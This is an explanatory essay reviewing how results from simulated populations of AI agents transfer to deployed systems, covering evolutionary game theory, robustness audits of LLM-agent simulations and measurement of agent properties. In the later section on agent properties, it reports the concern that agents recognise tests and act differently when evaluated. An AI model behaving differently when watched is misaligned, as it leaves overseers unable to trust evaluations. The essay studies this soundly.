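# From simulated populations of AI agents to deployed AI systems: which simplifications break the results, and how to report the numbers

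## What a simulated population of AI agents assumes

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task on someone's behalf and chooses its own steps. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, for example by haggling over prices, competing for the same online service or replying to one another's posts. To find out what happens when hundreds or thousands of them do this at once, researchers simulate populations of agents. Many of these simulations are stylised, which means that the researcher keeps a few features of the real situation and deliberately leaves out the rest. People ultimately care about the deployed system, which is an AI system in use with real users, tools and consequences. A result transfers if it holds in both the simulation and the deployed system.

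Much of the mathematics comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised contests between animals in 1973, and their approach, evolutionary game theory, treats what an individual gains from an encounter as its fitness. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes how researchers have since used it to study computerised systems and competition between AI developers. Social scientists have also long simulated societies of artificial agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that work was held back because researchers found it hard to verify that the behaviour was realistic and because simulating whole societies took a lot of computing.

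### Building the population

Each agent in a simulated population has a strategy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A payoff matrix is a table of what each agent earns for every pair of strategies that can meet. The researcher also decides who meets whom, usually starting with a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other.

After the meetings, strategies that earned more become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give two readings of this step. In the genetic reading, successful individuals leave more offspring, while in the cultural reading, individuals copy others who are doing better, which takes very little intelligence and no analysis of the game. The cultural reading fits AI agents better, because people choose their agents and can change them. For example, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026),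 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 users of AI assistants. The users tell each other which model they run, whether they told it to serve their own interests or the group's, and how well it has done, and they tend to copy peers who earn more.

The researcher then usually tracks the share of the population that follows each strategy over time, along with some measure of how well the group is doing overall. Willis and colleagues add up all players' rewards and rescale the total so that 0 is the worst the group could have done and 1 is the best.

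### Keepers and breakers

The following example and its payoffs are invented. Agents make agreements with one another, which some agents always keep and others always break.

| | when the partner keeps | when the partner breaks |
|---|---|---|
| a keeper earns | 4 | 0 |
| a breaker earns | 3 | 2 |

If a share x of the agents are keepers and agents meet at random, an agent's partner is a keeper with probability x and a breaker with probability 1 − x. A keeper therefore earns 4x on average, and a breaker earns 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x. Keepers do better when 4x > 2 + x, or x > 2/3. If 70% of the agents are keepers, a keeper earns 2.8 and a breaker 2.7, so keeping spreads. At 60%, a keeper earns 2.4 and a breaker 2.6, so keeping dies out.

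This 2/3 is the threshold share: the share of the population a strategy must exceed in order to spread. For any payoffs, write a for what a keeper earns from a keeper, b for a keeper with a breaker, c for a breaker with a keeper and d for two breakers. The threshold share is then

(d − b) / (a − c + d − b)

which here gives (2 − 0) / (4 − 3 + 2 − 0) = 2/3. The formula is easier to remember as a comparison of two differences. Facing a keeper, it pays to keep, and the advantage is a − c = 1. Facing a breaker, it pays to break, and the advantage is d − b = 2. Because the second advantage is twice as large, an agent needs to meet keepers twice as often as breakers before keeping pays.

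Only those two differences affect the outcome. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, point out that in an infinite well-mixed population, adding the same amount to every entry in a column leaves the outcome unchanged. A bonus of 10 for anyone who meets a keeper would raise every agent's average payoff but leave the threshold at 2/3.

The formula describes a tipping point only when a is greater than c and d is greater than b. *Density games* (Novak, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2013) calls such a system bistable, because the population ends up all playing one strategy or all playing the other, depending on its starting mix. It gives the stag hunt as the standard case, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. With other payoffs, one strategy may win from every starting mix, the two may settle into a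 stable mixture, or neither may have an advantage.

A bistable population can settle on the strategy that earns everyone less. Each agent earns 4 in a population of keepers and only 2 in a population of breakers, yet breaking wins whenever keepers start at less than 67% of the population. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy that wins from the wider range of starting points "risk dominant", which here is breaking.

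### The replicator equation

So far the example gives the direction of change but no speed. The replicator equation supplies one. Its rule is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. In symbols, with xᵢ for the share of strategy i, πᵢ for its payoff and π̄ for the average payoff:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) traces the equation to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and by Friedman in 1991. Under certain conditions, the equation also describes how some simple learning algorithms adjust their behaviour.

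For the keepers, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). At a 70% share, keepers earn 2.8 against an average of 2.77, so their share grows at a rate of 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 per unit of time. At 60% it shrinks at a rate of 0.048. At exactly 2/3 it stays constant, but any small change sends it toward 0% or 100%. The equation doesn't specify the unit of time, so the researcher can choose an hour or a year.

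The equation also describes an infinitely large population, where chance averages out. A program that simulates individual agents has to use a finite one. In a common version that Traulsen and Hauert describe, the program picks two agents at random, and one copies the other with probability 1 / (1 + e^(w(own payoff − other's payoff))), where w sets how strongly payoffs matter. With 100 agents, 70 of them keepers, and w = 1, a breaker compared with a keeper switches with a probability of about 52%, and a keeper compared with a breaker switches with a probability of about 48%. Chance can easily outweigh such a small difference. Traulsen and Hauert's formula for the probability that a strategy takes over gives the keepers about a 68% chance of winning. If they start with 60 of the 100, below the threshold, they still win about one run in ten. With 700 keepers among 1,000 agents, they win about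 96% of runs. Even within the model, then, the threshold is sharp only when the population is very large.

### Five assumptions behind "67%"

Suppose a researcher reports that agents will keep their agreements once more than 67% of them do. That claim depends on a large population and five other assumptions, and deployed systems look different on each of those five.

1. Agents meet in pairs and at random. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, as Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found among 17,417 participants; Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found participation similarly lopsided in the platform's first three and a half days.
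2. Strategies are fixed. Deployed agents may keep notes on their own mistakes and reread them, as in the IBM products that *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that an agent can learn from feedback in its ordinary work even when its underlying model never changes.
3. The measure of x is truthful. The simulator holds a list of who is a keeper, whereas operators of deployed agents have to judge from behaviour: in a survey of 306 practitioners, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026).
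4. The payoffs are known. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices without noticing.
5. Timing is simple, with everyone meeting, scoring and updating in step. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each action, while 68% of the agents in the practitioners' survey ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, so there is no common clock.

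Researchers make these assumptions because the mathematics becomes hard or impossible without them. Adami and colleagues acknowledge that the replicator equation describes an idealised situation, and they simulate individual agents to get beyond it. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, credit stylised models with deep insights into markets and conflicts, but add that applying one to a real case takes judgement about the complications its builder left out. They also worry that the need for a tractable model may systematically favour some features of the world over others. If so, agreement among ten stylised models is weaker evidence than it looks, because their builders probably all left out the same things.

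A more detailed simulation does not remove the problem either. Wellman and colleagues survey a method in which researchers run a detailed simulator many times and estimate the payoff matrix from the results. The estimated payoffs carry sampling error, the matrix covers only the strategies the researchers included, and the simulator only approximates the real situation.

### Direction, threshold and value

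A simulation like this one yields several results, and whether it transfers is a separate question for each. For example, a fine of 0.5 on any breaker who cheats a keeper lowers the payoff c from 3 to 2.5 and the threshold share from 67% to 57%. A researcher could claim from this that fines help keepers (the direction of an effect), that a tipping point exists, or that it lies at 57%.

These claims differ a good deal in how sensitive they are to errors in the payoffs. If cheating a keeper actually pays 3.5 before any fine, the threshold share is 80% instead of 67%. If it pays 4.5, there is no threshold, because breakers out-earn keepers at every share. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, where each agent does better by breaking, whatever its partner does. The fine still helps keepers in both cases because it only reduces what breakers earn, though in the prisoner's dilemma a fine of 0.5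 is too small to save them. An error in the payoffs therefore almost always changes the threshold's value, but it removes the threshold only if it changes which strategy is better against a given partner. Neither error here changes the direction of the fine's effect.

Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) applies the replicator equation to 14 competing decks in a trading card game and presents the results as indications of whether each deck would become more or less popular. According to the paper, even these indications require fairly similar players, largely unstructured matchmaking, and public results that let everyone copy recent winners. Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". They look for the states towards which a population drifts and make no claim about how long a real population would take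 to reach them.

But even the direction of a simulated effect is not always reliable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies, their customers, funders and regulators all respond to benchmark scores. In the runs where a language model made the main strategic decisions, making benchmarks fully private, so that the evaluator withholds their questions and weighting, narrowed the gap between published scores and what users actually experience on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, as one would expect, but widened it on the other three. Someone who had simulated only one of the 13 could have confidently drawn a conclusion that was wrong for some of the others.

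### Rule-based agents and LLM agents

In a rule-based simulation, a programmer writes down everything an agent can do. The keepers and breakers are an extreme case, with one rule each. In Han's richer model of an AI race, competing teams choose in every round of development whether to follow safety precautions. For some combinations of development speed and disaster risk, unsafe development spreads even though safe development would be better for everyone, and Han argues for regulation in those cases. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models people who avoid AI, use it as a complement, or use it as a substitute. Both ways of using AI do better than avoiding it, but substituters can invade a population of complementers. Models like these are easy to inspect because a reader can trace an odd result back to the rules.

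An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In an LLM-agent simulation, the researcher describes a situation in words and the model decides what to do. The agents can negotiate, use background knowledge and show distinct personalities without anyone programming these by hand. But their behavior can also depend on details that ought not to matter, such as whether instructions are formatted as a paragraph or a table, which would make no difference to a rule-based agent. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had LLM agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and changed only the layout of the text describing an agent's character, not its content. Cooperation shifted by as much as 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change shifted it by one point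 in another.

Using LLM agents does not automatically bring a simulation closer to deployment, because all five assumptions can remain. The agents may use the same kind of model as a deployed agent, but the researcher can still have them meet in pairs, in orderly rounds, for payoffs stated in the prompt.

Some studies combine fixed rules with language models. Willis and colleagues ask a language model to describe a strategy in plain language and then turn it into code, which plays the game. They collected 9,216 strategies from three models this way. The agents inherit the model's habits of reasoning, but their rules stay fixed and a person can read them before the simulation starts. Dave and colleagues run their market in two versions, one with hand-written decision rules and one with LLM decision-makers. They ran the rule-based version 50 times per condition and the LLM version 10 times,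 using the former for statistics and the latter mainly to examine the reasoning behind decisions. On private benchmarks, the two versions agreed about the direction of the effect in 12 of 13 cases, but in a small separate comparison about market concentration they showed opposite effects. The paper acknowledges that both versions compute benchmark scores in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that the scoring is realistic.

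Researchers draw different lessons from this. Dave and colleagues defend deliberately simple models as a source of hypotheses that others must then test against the world. Ye and colleagues want researchers to claim only what their checks support, which means first showing that a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation and its agents. Others work on realistic test environments and field observation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveys evaluations of this kind, in which an agent attempts a long, difficult real-world task while people study in detail what it does.

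## The case for deliberately simple models

Defenders of deliberately simple simulations argue that a researcher who wrote every rule knows exactly what the simulation leaves out. They rarely claim that deployed systems resemble these simulations. A well-known example of such a simulation is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation in cities, which can be run with only a sheet of paper and some coins.

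### Segregation on a checkerboard

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes the model, which Schelling set out in a 1978 book. The reader draws an eight-by-eight grid and scatters dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. The dimes stand for people in one group and the pennies for people in another. A person is content if, for example, at least a third of the people on the surrounding squares belong to their own group. The reader moves each discontented person to the nearest empty square where they would be content, and repeats this until everyone is content.

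The coins end up in sharply separate blocks, although the rule lets a coin stay where it is if just a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. The blocks form because every move changes the neighbourhood of other coins. A dime with six neighbours, two of them dimes, is exactly at the one-third threshold. If one of those two leaves, the share drops to one in five and the first dime has to move too, which may force other dimes nearby to move.

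Schelling's model of coins on a board shows that much milder preferences could produce a sharply divided city, so the division does not prove that residents want it. Schelling offered no forecast for any city, and Sugden points out that he never stated a testable hypothesis. Income differences or discrimination by lenders could also divide a city, and because the model leaves both out, it cannot be used to determine which cause was at work in Detroit.

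### Giving up precision

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, explained why a model that leaves nothing out would fail in his field. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers of the time could not have solved the equations, and any solution would have been too complicated to mean anything to a reader. Faster computers have made such equations easier to solve, but they haven't made the solutions easier to understand. Likewise, a researcher can now run hundreds of LLM agents and still not know why they behaved as they did.

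Levins argued that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. He preferred to give up precision and predict only that one quantity would be larger than another. The example of keepers and breakers gives up realism instead, since it produces an exact threshold of 67% from conditions that no deployed system meets. Someone following his advice would drop the number and claim only that lowering the payoff for cheating a keeper lowers the threshold share, which holds for any payoffs that produce a threshold.

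Whether a simplification is acceptable also depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed an unchanging environment, though they knew that real environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution, and Levins thought that a varying environment would only have complicated the answer. By 1966, biologists were asking how species evolve in varied environments, and the same assumption would have excluded what they were studying. Similarly, a model with fixed strategies may be good enough for asking whether agents that break agreements could spread just because users copy each other's choices, but it can't show what an agent learns from being cheated.

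### Changing one thing at a time

Dave and colleagues describe their simulation of the market for AI evaluation as "a laboratory, not a crystal ball". They use it to generate hypotheses and write that it doesn't predict any real market. They ask what happens when an evaluator stops publishing its benchmarks, which would be hard to answer by observation alone. Outsiders can't observe an AI company's true capability or how it divides its research budget, and there has been no real case in which a set of benchmarks stayed the same and only their secrecy changed. In a simulation, the researcher can change only the secrecy and see how the companies respond.

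When Dave and colleagues left out the responses and applied the private scoring to the companies' starting capabilities, they got the direction of the effect wrong for three of the 13 benchmarks. A quick calculation on paper would have given the same wrong direction.

Dave and colleagues rate each of their assumptions as calibrated, anchored to outside evidence or stipulated. The weights that define what each benchmark measures are stipulated, and every score depends on them, so a critic can see which assumptions to question first. That is much harder when the assumptions are habits a language model picked up in training. Dave and colleagues limit their finding to markets where public leaderboards drive decisions. They say it is unclear whether the same mechanism would operate where a regulator has to approve products or where buyers run their own trials.

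### Evolutionary models of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends both evolutionary game theory and agent-based models for studying populations of AI agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues value evolutionary game theory partly for the idea of frequency-dependent selection, where a behaviour's success depends on how common it is. Researchers have used it to explain animal conflict and human cooperation. The keepers are a small example, since keeping benefits an agent only once enough agents do it.

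Hammond and colleagues also stress the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behaviour, or how quickly users and developers replace one agent with another. It is the number w in the copying rule that Traulsen and Hauert describe. Experimenters can measure w, but the value usually applies only to one population and one setting.

Agent-based models, which simulate each agent separately, could help researchers study how a network's size and structure affect what happens in it. Hammond and colleagues say it is difficult to make such a simulation faithful enough to predict anything yet simple enough to analyse. A large population of the most advanced LLM agents would cost too much to simulate. They suggest that researchers might fine-tune smaller models to stand in for the large ones within a narrow domain.

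They leave open which evolutionary concepts need to be revised for AI, and call for theoretical work to settle it. The clearest candidate in their account is adaptation. Natural selection is slow and works on limited genetic differences, whereas a developer can retrain an agent, rewrite its components or change its prompt, and agents can quickly pass one another large amounts of information. The replicator equation can't represent any of this, because it only changes the shares of existing strategies. But because AI agents change quickly, modellers may be able to check their models against them sooner than a biologist could against animals.

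Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose a larger research programme along these lines, on societies in which people and AI systems live together. It would study how cooperation and trust evolve in these societies, how AI changes culture, how language and behaviour shape each other, and what people delegate to machines. It would also cover how humans and AI systems differ in the way they reach judgements, and how AI development and regulation influence each other. Three of the paper's seven authors also contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the two are not independent endorsements.

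Han and colleagues defend models whose artificial agents follow a single hard-coded rule. They concede that current agents are far more complex, but cite experiments in which very simple behaviour was enough to change what a group did. In one, a few bots acting at random helped people coordinate across a network. In another, players who cooperated consistently kept more self-interested people cooperating.

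Models also suggest that a small share of unconditional cooperators can stabilise cooperation. Han and colleagues note that this depends on the intensity of selection. It also depends on the game. If 10% of agents are permanent keepers and the rest copy whatever earns more, keepers must still make up 67% of the whole population. That means 63% of the agents that can change must be keepers, so the permanent keepers help only a little.

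Han and colleagues acknowledge that these models leave out how laws and norms change along with the technology, and how widely both people and agents vary. Most models also treat artificial agents as independent, though agents that belong to one company may act together. Two agents that behave identically may reason differently, and so learn different things from the same outcome. Han and colleagues want experiments to test the models' assumptions as well as their predictions.

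### When different models agree

To check whether a result depends on a simplification, Levins proposed building several models of the same problem that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and from one with a continuous range of habitats. Both models ignored genetics, so he also tried a model with one gene in two variants.

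The method's weakness is that agreement among models is no evidence about an assumption they all share. Levins gives an example in which two quite different models both imply that species which reproduce faster have smaller average populations. But in both models a high reproduction rate, r, also makes an oversized population crash faster, an effect nobody intended when defining r. He showed that a small change to the simpler model can reverse the result. If outside predators remove a fraction p of the animals per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the number the environment can support. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and a faster-breeding one with r = 0.5 settles at 800.

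The same problem can arise with keepers and breakers. A researcher could replace the replicator equation with a rule that agents copy peers that earn more, or that each agent switches to whichever strategy currently earns more. In a large population, all three rules give a threshold of 67%. But they all assume that agents meet at random, so the matching thresholds are not evidence that real agents meet that way.

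Defenders of simple models respond by varying the shared assumption too. Suppose that a fifth of each agent's meetings are with its own kind and the rest are random. A keeper then earns 0.8 + 3.2x and a breaker 2 + 0.8x, so the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. If breakers who cheat a keeper also pay a fine of 0.5, the threshold is 43%, compared with 57% when all meetings are random. The thresholds depend heavily on how agents meet, but the fine lowers the threshold in both cases.

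This is a good reply, but only for assumptions that someone has thought to question. It sometimes exposes a weak one. When Dave and colleagues counted only the consumers who care most about safety, it changed whether privacy narrowed or widened the gap on four of the 13 benchmarks.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection in 1993. If every model in a set is false, a result can be false even though they all imply it. Levins answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that models are partly true. The models share a core, C, and differ in their simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C leads to a result R with each V, and the Vs cover every possibility, then C alone implies R. The Vs seldom cover every possibility, so a researcher can usually conclude only that C tends to lead to R. Researchers still have to use observation to guide their choice of C and to test its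 predictions.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen responds to a 2025 paper in which McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that a derivation only establishes a logical truth, so it is unclear what anyone learns from another derivation. Lehtinen replies that modellers cannot see all the consequences of their assumptions in advance, and do learn something when they find that a result does not depend on a particular simplification. But he accepts that this alone adds no empirical support. Evidence can support the result only indirectly, through core assumptions that observation has already confirmed. For AI agents, that means a hundred models in which users copy successful peers could strengthen the case that copying creates a tipping point without showing that users copy one another.

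### Credible worlds

Sugden likewise observes that reasoning about robustness "remains in the world of models". The researcher eventually has to move from imaginary cities to real ones, and deduction cannot justify that step. Sugden suggests that researchers can take it with more confidence when the model describes a world that could exist. People already make similar inferences between real places. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, and the imaginary cities on Schelling's board serve as further examples for the same inference.

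He compares such models to realistic novels. Readers accept that the events never happened but object when a character acts implausibly. A model's assumptions should fit together, so that its agents are not brilliant in one situation and clumsy in the next merely because the modeller needs them to be. The assumptions should also fit what researchers know about real-world causes. Other details can be arbitrary, like a character's name and age in a novel. By this standard, a checkerboard is a harmless choice, but assuming that AI agents act independently may not be if a handful of companies run most of the real ones.

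Credibility is a loose standard, and Sugden says he cannot give a complete account of it. In a later paper, he still defended credible worlds but regretted having called Schelling's modelling strategy "clearly realist". Readers may also believe a model because its story is well told. Sugden notes that economists use rhetorical devices that tend to hide the gap between model and world.

### Mechanisms, directions and conditions

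At a minimum, a simple model establishes a possible mechanism, but possible mechanisms are easy to find. Levins remarked that almost any plausible relation probably occurs somewhere in nature, if only rarely and slightly. Schelling's mechanism was worth knowing about because it undermined a natural inference from what people could see in their own cities.

A simple model can also support a claim about the direction of an effect, if that direction stays the same when the model is changed. Levins distinguished the direction of a process's effect from the final outcome, because other processes may have stronger opposing effects. For instance, a fine on cheating can help agents that don't cheat and still be too small to stop them from dying out.

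A claim about direction should come with the conditions under which it held. For example, a defender of simple models could say that fining breakers who cheat keepers should lower the share of keepers needed for keeping to spread, provided that users copy whichever agents earn more. Someone could test this by introducing the fine on one platform and not on a similar one. The model's figure of 57% for that share is not a sound estimate, because it depends on invented payoffs and fell to 43% when agents met their own kind more often.

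Levins judged models by whether they generate good testable hypotheses, but generating hypotheses is useful only if somebody then tests them. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that their finding still needs to be tested on real leaderboards.

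## The case for auditing simulations and testing agents first

Some researchers think that simulated games support very few claims about real AI agents without much more checking. One proposal is to run robustness audits, which involve changing details of a simulation that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the result still holds. Another is to set the games aside for now and test agents one at a time for properties such as whether they keep their word.

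### One character in three layouts

The main evidence for audits is a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which Ye and colleagues shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points by changing the layout of the agents' character description. In each round, both agents earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Both agents run on the same model and receive the same description of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran the game 30 times with each.

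They repeated the comparison in a longer follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). With the paragraph, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds, and with the bulleted list in 23%. Here is how far cooperation moved in each model, in percentage points, when the list or the table replaced the paragraph:

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
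|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording, which could explain their different results. However, the list and the table contain the same four phrases, with only labels such as "Goal" and "Style" added to the table, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more often with the table. The results also don't follow a pattern that would let a researcher skip the check. For example, someone who had compared only the paragraph and the table on GPT-5.2 would have concluded that layout is harmless.

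Other changes had smaller effects. When the instructions described defecting as exploiting the other player, GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more often. Changing how the agents saw the record of earlier rounds shifted its cooperation rate by at most 6 points.

Having agents play copies of themselves can also hide a difference. GPT-5.2 agents with the table and those with the paragraph both cooperated almost all the time when each group played against itself. But Ye and colleagues report that the agents with the table earned 2 points a round more against a program that always cooperates. Defecting against that program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the agents with the table always defected and those with the paragraph always cooperated.

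Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network on which 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation posted and replied to one another for 15 rounds. When the starting network had slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Who knows whom could well matter on a real network too, so this effect isn't a flaw in the simulation. But a claim about echo chambers has to come with a description of the network.

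The two papers report different results for some of the smaller effects. In the first, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of same-side interactions by 2.6 points, and making the agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, more frequent activity raised the share by 3.2 points, while the longer feed added only 0.6 points, which was not significant. The follow-up used different statistical tests, but that cannot explain why the effect of the longer feed was smaller. An audit also consists of simulations, so somebody should repeat it before relying on the details.

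### People and AI agents as targets

Ye and colleagues are mainly concerned with simulations of human societies. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) has the same focus and reviews 35 studies that used LLM agents to stand in for people. Rule-based simulations were already hard to validate, because they contain many assumptions and there is often little data to check them against. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the problem worse. Nobody can say exactly why a model gave a particular answer, and it may answer differently next time. Models asked to play members of a social group tend to exaggerate stereotypes. They can also behave erratically in situations unlike their training data, which are often the ones researchers want to simulate.

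Models are also trained on the scientific literature. If simulated users form an echo chamber, the model may be reproducing descriptions of echo chambers from its training data, and a comparison with published findings won't reveal this.

Of the 35 studies, 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. In some, the judge was another language model. Most of the studies drew their conclusions from a single run. One person classified the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so newer work may do better.

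Some of these worries are smaller when the simulation is about AI agents. A model that caricatures voters is a poor substitute for them, but a deployed agent may run on the same model as the simulation. In a simulation of people, any effect of prompt layout is an error, because a person's behaviour doesn't depend on how a description of them is formatted. Deployed agents do work from written instructions, so if GPT-5.2 cooperates less when its instructions are bulleted, deployed agents that run on it might do the same. A researcher would then need to know how their operators write instructions. Recall is a problem in both cases, because a model may recognise the textbook prisoner's dilemma but not the same incentives in a negotiation over delivery dates.

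### Whether agents can follow the game

An agent can return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, therefore test comprehension before they interpret play. Their game is a race between AI companies, based partly on earlier work by Han, a co-author. In each round, a company chooses to develop safely and advance by 1, or unsafely and advance by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at a random point, when the company in front wins a prize of 100. The more often the winner chose the unsafe option, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned.

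Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 41 questions about this race, in several versions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and gave correct expected payoffs 17% of the time. The model could reproduce the rules but usually failed to apply them over several rounds.

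Pham and colleagues then told the model different stories about the same race and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Several of the stories changed how the model played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The model had also failed a comprehension test for this version, so they describe the result as sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategy.

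The paper's weak point is that it reports this audit only for Qwen, even though it also compares seven other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with human players. One comparison shows why averages can mislead. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option in 54% of its first five rounds, and people did so in 56%. But the opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it was of little use for predicting the model's choices. This is a useful finding about how the model behaved, but we still don't know whether the model understood the race. A stronger model might pass the questions that Qwen failed.

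Some claims don't require agents to understand what they are doing. A strategy can spread by copying alone, and an agent that breaks an agreement because of an arithmetic mistake hurts its partner as much as one that breaks it deliberately. Understanding matters when a researcher wants to explain why an agent made a choice, or to predict what it would do if the payoffs changed.

### Measuring properties of agents

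Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that testing agents on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help much. Such games are so simple that their results may not generalise. More complicated games don't solve this, because they make it hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or just failed to reason well.

Agents also behave differently when a prompt reframes a game without changing its incentives. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reworks published results for three models and four games. It conservatively estimates that models cooperated 31 percentage points more often when the prompt described sharing among friends than when it described business.

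Tilli also objects to the word "cooperation". An agent that isn't competently pursuing any goal may cooperate without any strategic intention. It may keep an agreement because it didn't notice the advantage of breaking it, in which case a more capable successor might behave quite differently. Researchers would then be wrong to treat the first agent's behaviour as a sign of safety.

Tilli also worries that agents recognise when someone is testing them and act accordingly. A game between two anonymous players is very unlike the work people give deployed agents, so it may be especially easy to recognise as a test. Her evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. Her point about incompetent agents should weaken as agents improve, which she expects, but the problem of agents recognising tests will probably get worse.

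Tilli would have some researchers measure how far an agent has a given property, and others find out how that property affects what happens when agents interact. Her list of properties, which came out of a 2025 workshop, includes trustworthiness, meaning that an agent keeps its commitments even when that leaves it worse off and avoids making ones it may not be able to keep, and exploitability, which is how easily other agents can take advantage of it. She doesn't assume that every property on the list is good or bad in itself, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. She also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do, since an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do it.

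The keepers and breakers example can show how to use a measured property in a prediction. Suppose keepers sometimes fail to follow their instructions and therefore honour an agreement only with probability r. Keepers do better than breakers only if their partners honour agreements more than two-thirds of the time, so the threshold share of keepers rises from 2/3 to 2/(3r). If r is 90%, the threshold is 74%. If r is below two-thirds, breakers do better even when almost everyone else is a keeper.

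Exploitability affects the threshold differently. Suppose keepers are fully reliable with each other but recognise half of the breakers they meet, and break against those. A keeper then earns an average of 1 against a breaker instead of 0, and a breaker earns 2.5 against a keeper instead of 3. The threshold drops from 67% to 40%. These figures still depend on invented payoffs and random meetings, but a researcher could measure both reliability and exploitability in a real agent.

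Measuring these properties is hard because layout can again change the results. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.2 kept agreements at the same rates as it cooperated. The threshold would be 68% with the paragraph, but there would be no threshold with the bulleted list, because agents would keep too few agreements for keeping them ever to be worthwhile. Tilli proposes testing one property in many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from the effects of framing and reasoning ability. She also thinks that at least some of these tasks would be harder to recognise as tests than a textbook game.

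Tilli notes that an agent can show a property among some agents and not among others, so even a well-measured property may not carry over to a new group. The properties also overlap. For instance, how easy an agent is to exploit may depend heavily on what it assumes about strangers. She admits it is uncertain how much the approach depends on defining the properties correctly, and whether earlier results would still be useful if researchers later found they had left out or misunderstood an important one.

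### Replies from simulators

Sensitivity to wording is not an objection to rule-based models such as Schelling's coin model, because they don't use written instructions. Larooij and Törnberg accept simple models as legitimate for studying a mechanism, because a reader can see how the result comes about. They think simulations with LLM agents risk losing that clarity without gaining solid evidence.

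But this reply holds only for claims about the model. Anyone who applies a rule-based result to agents that run on GPT-5.2 assumes that those agents follow a stable rule, and the experiments on layout give a reason to doubt that. Rule-based models also contain arbitrary choices, such as how agents copy one another. Levins's method of comparing models amounts to an audit of those choices.

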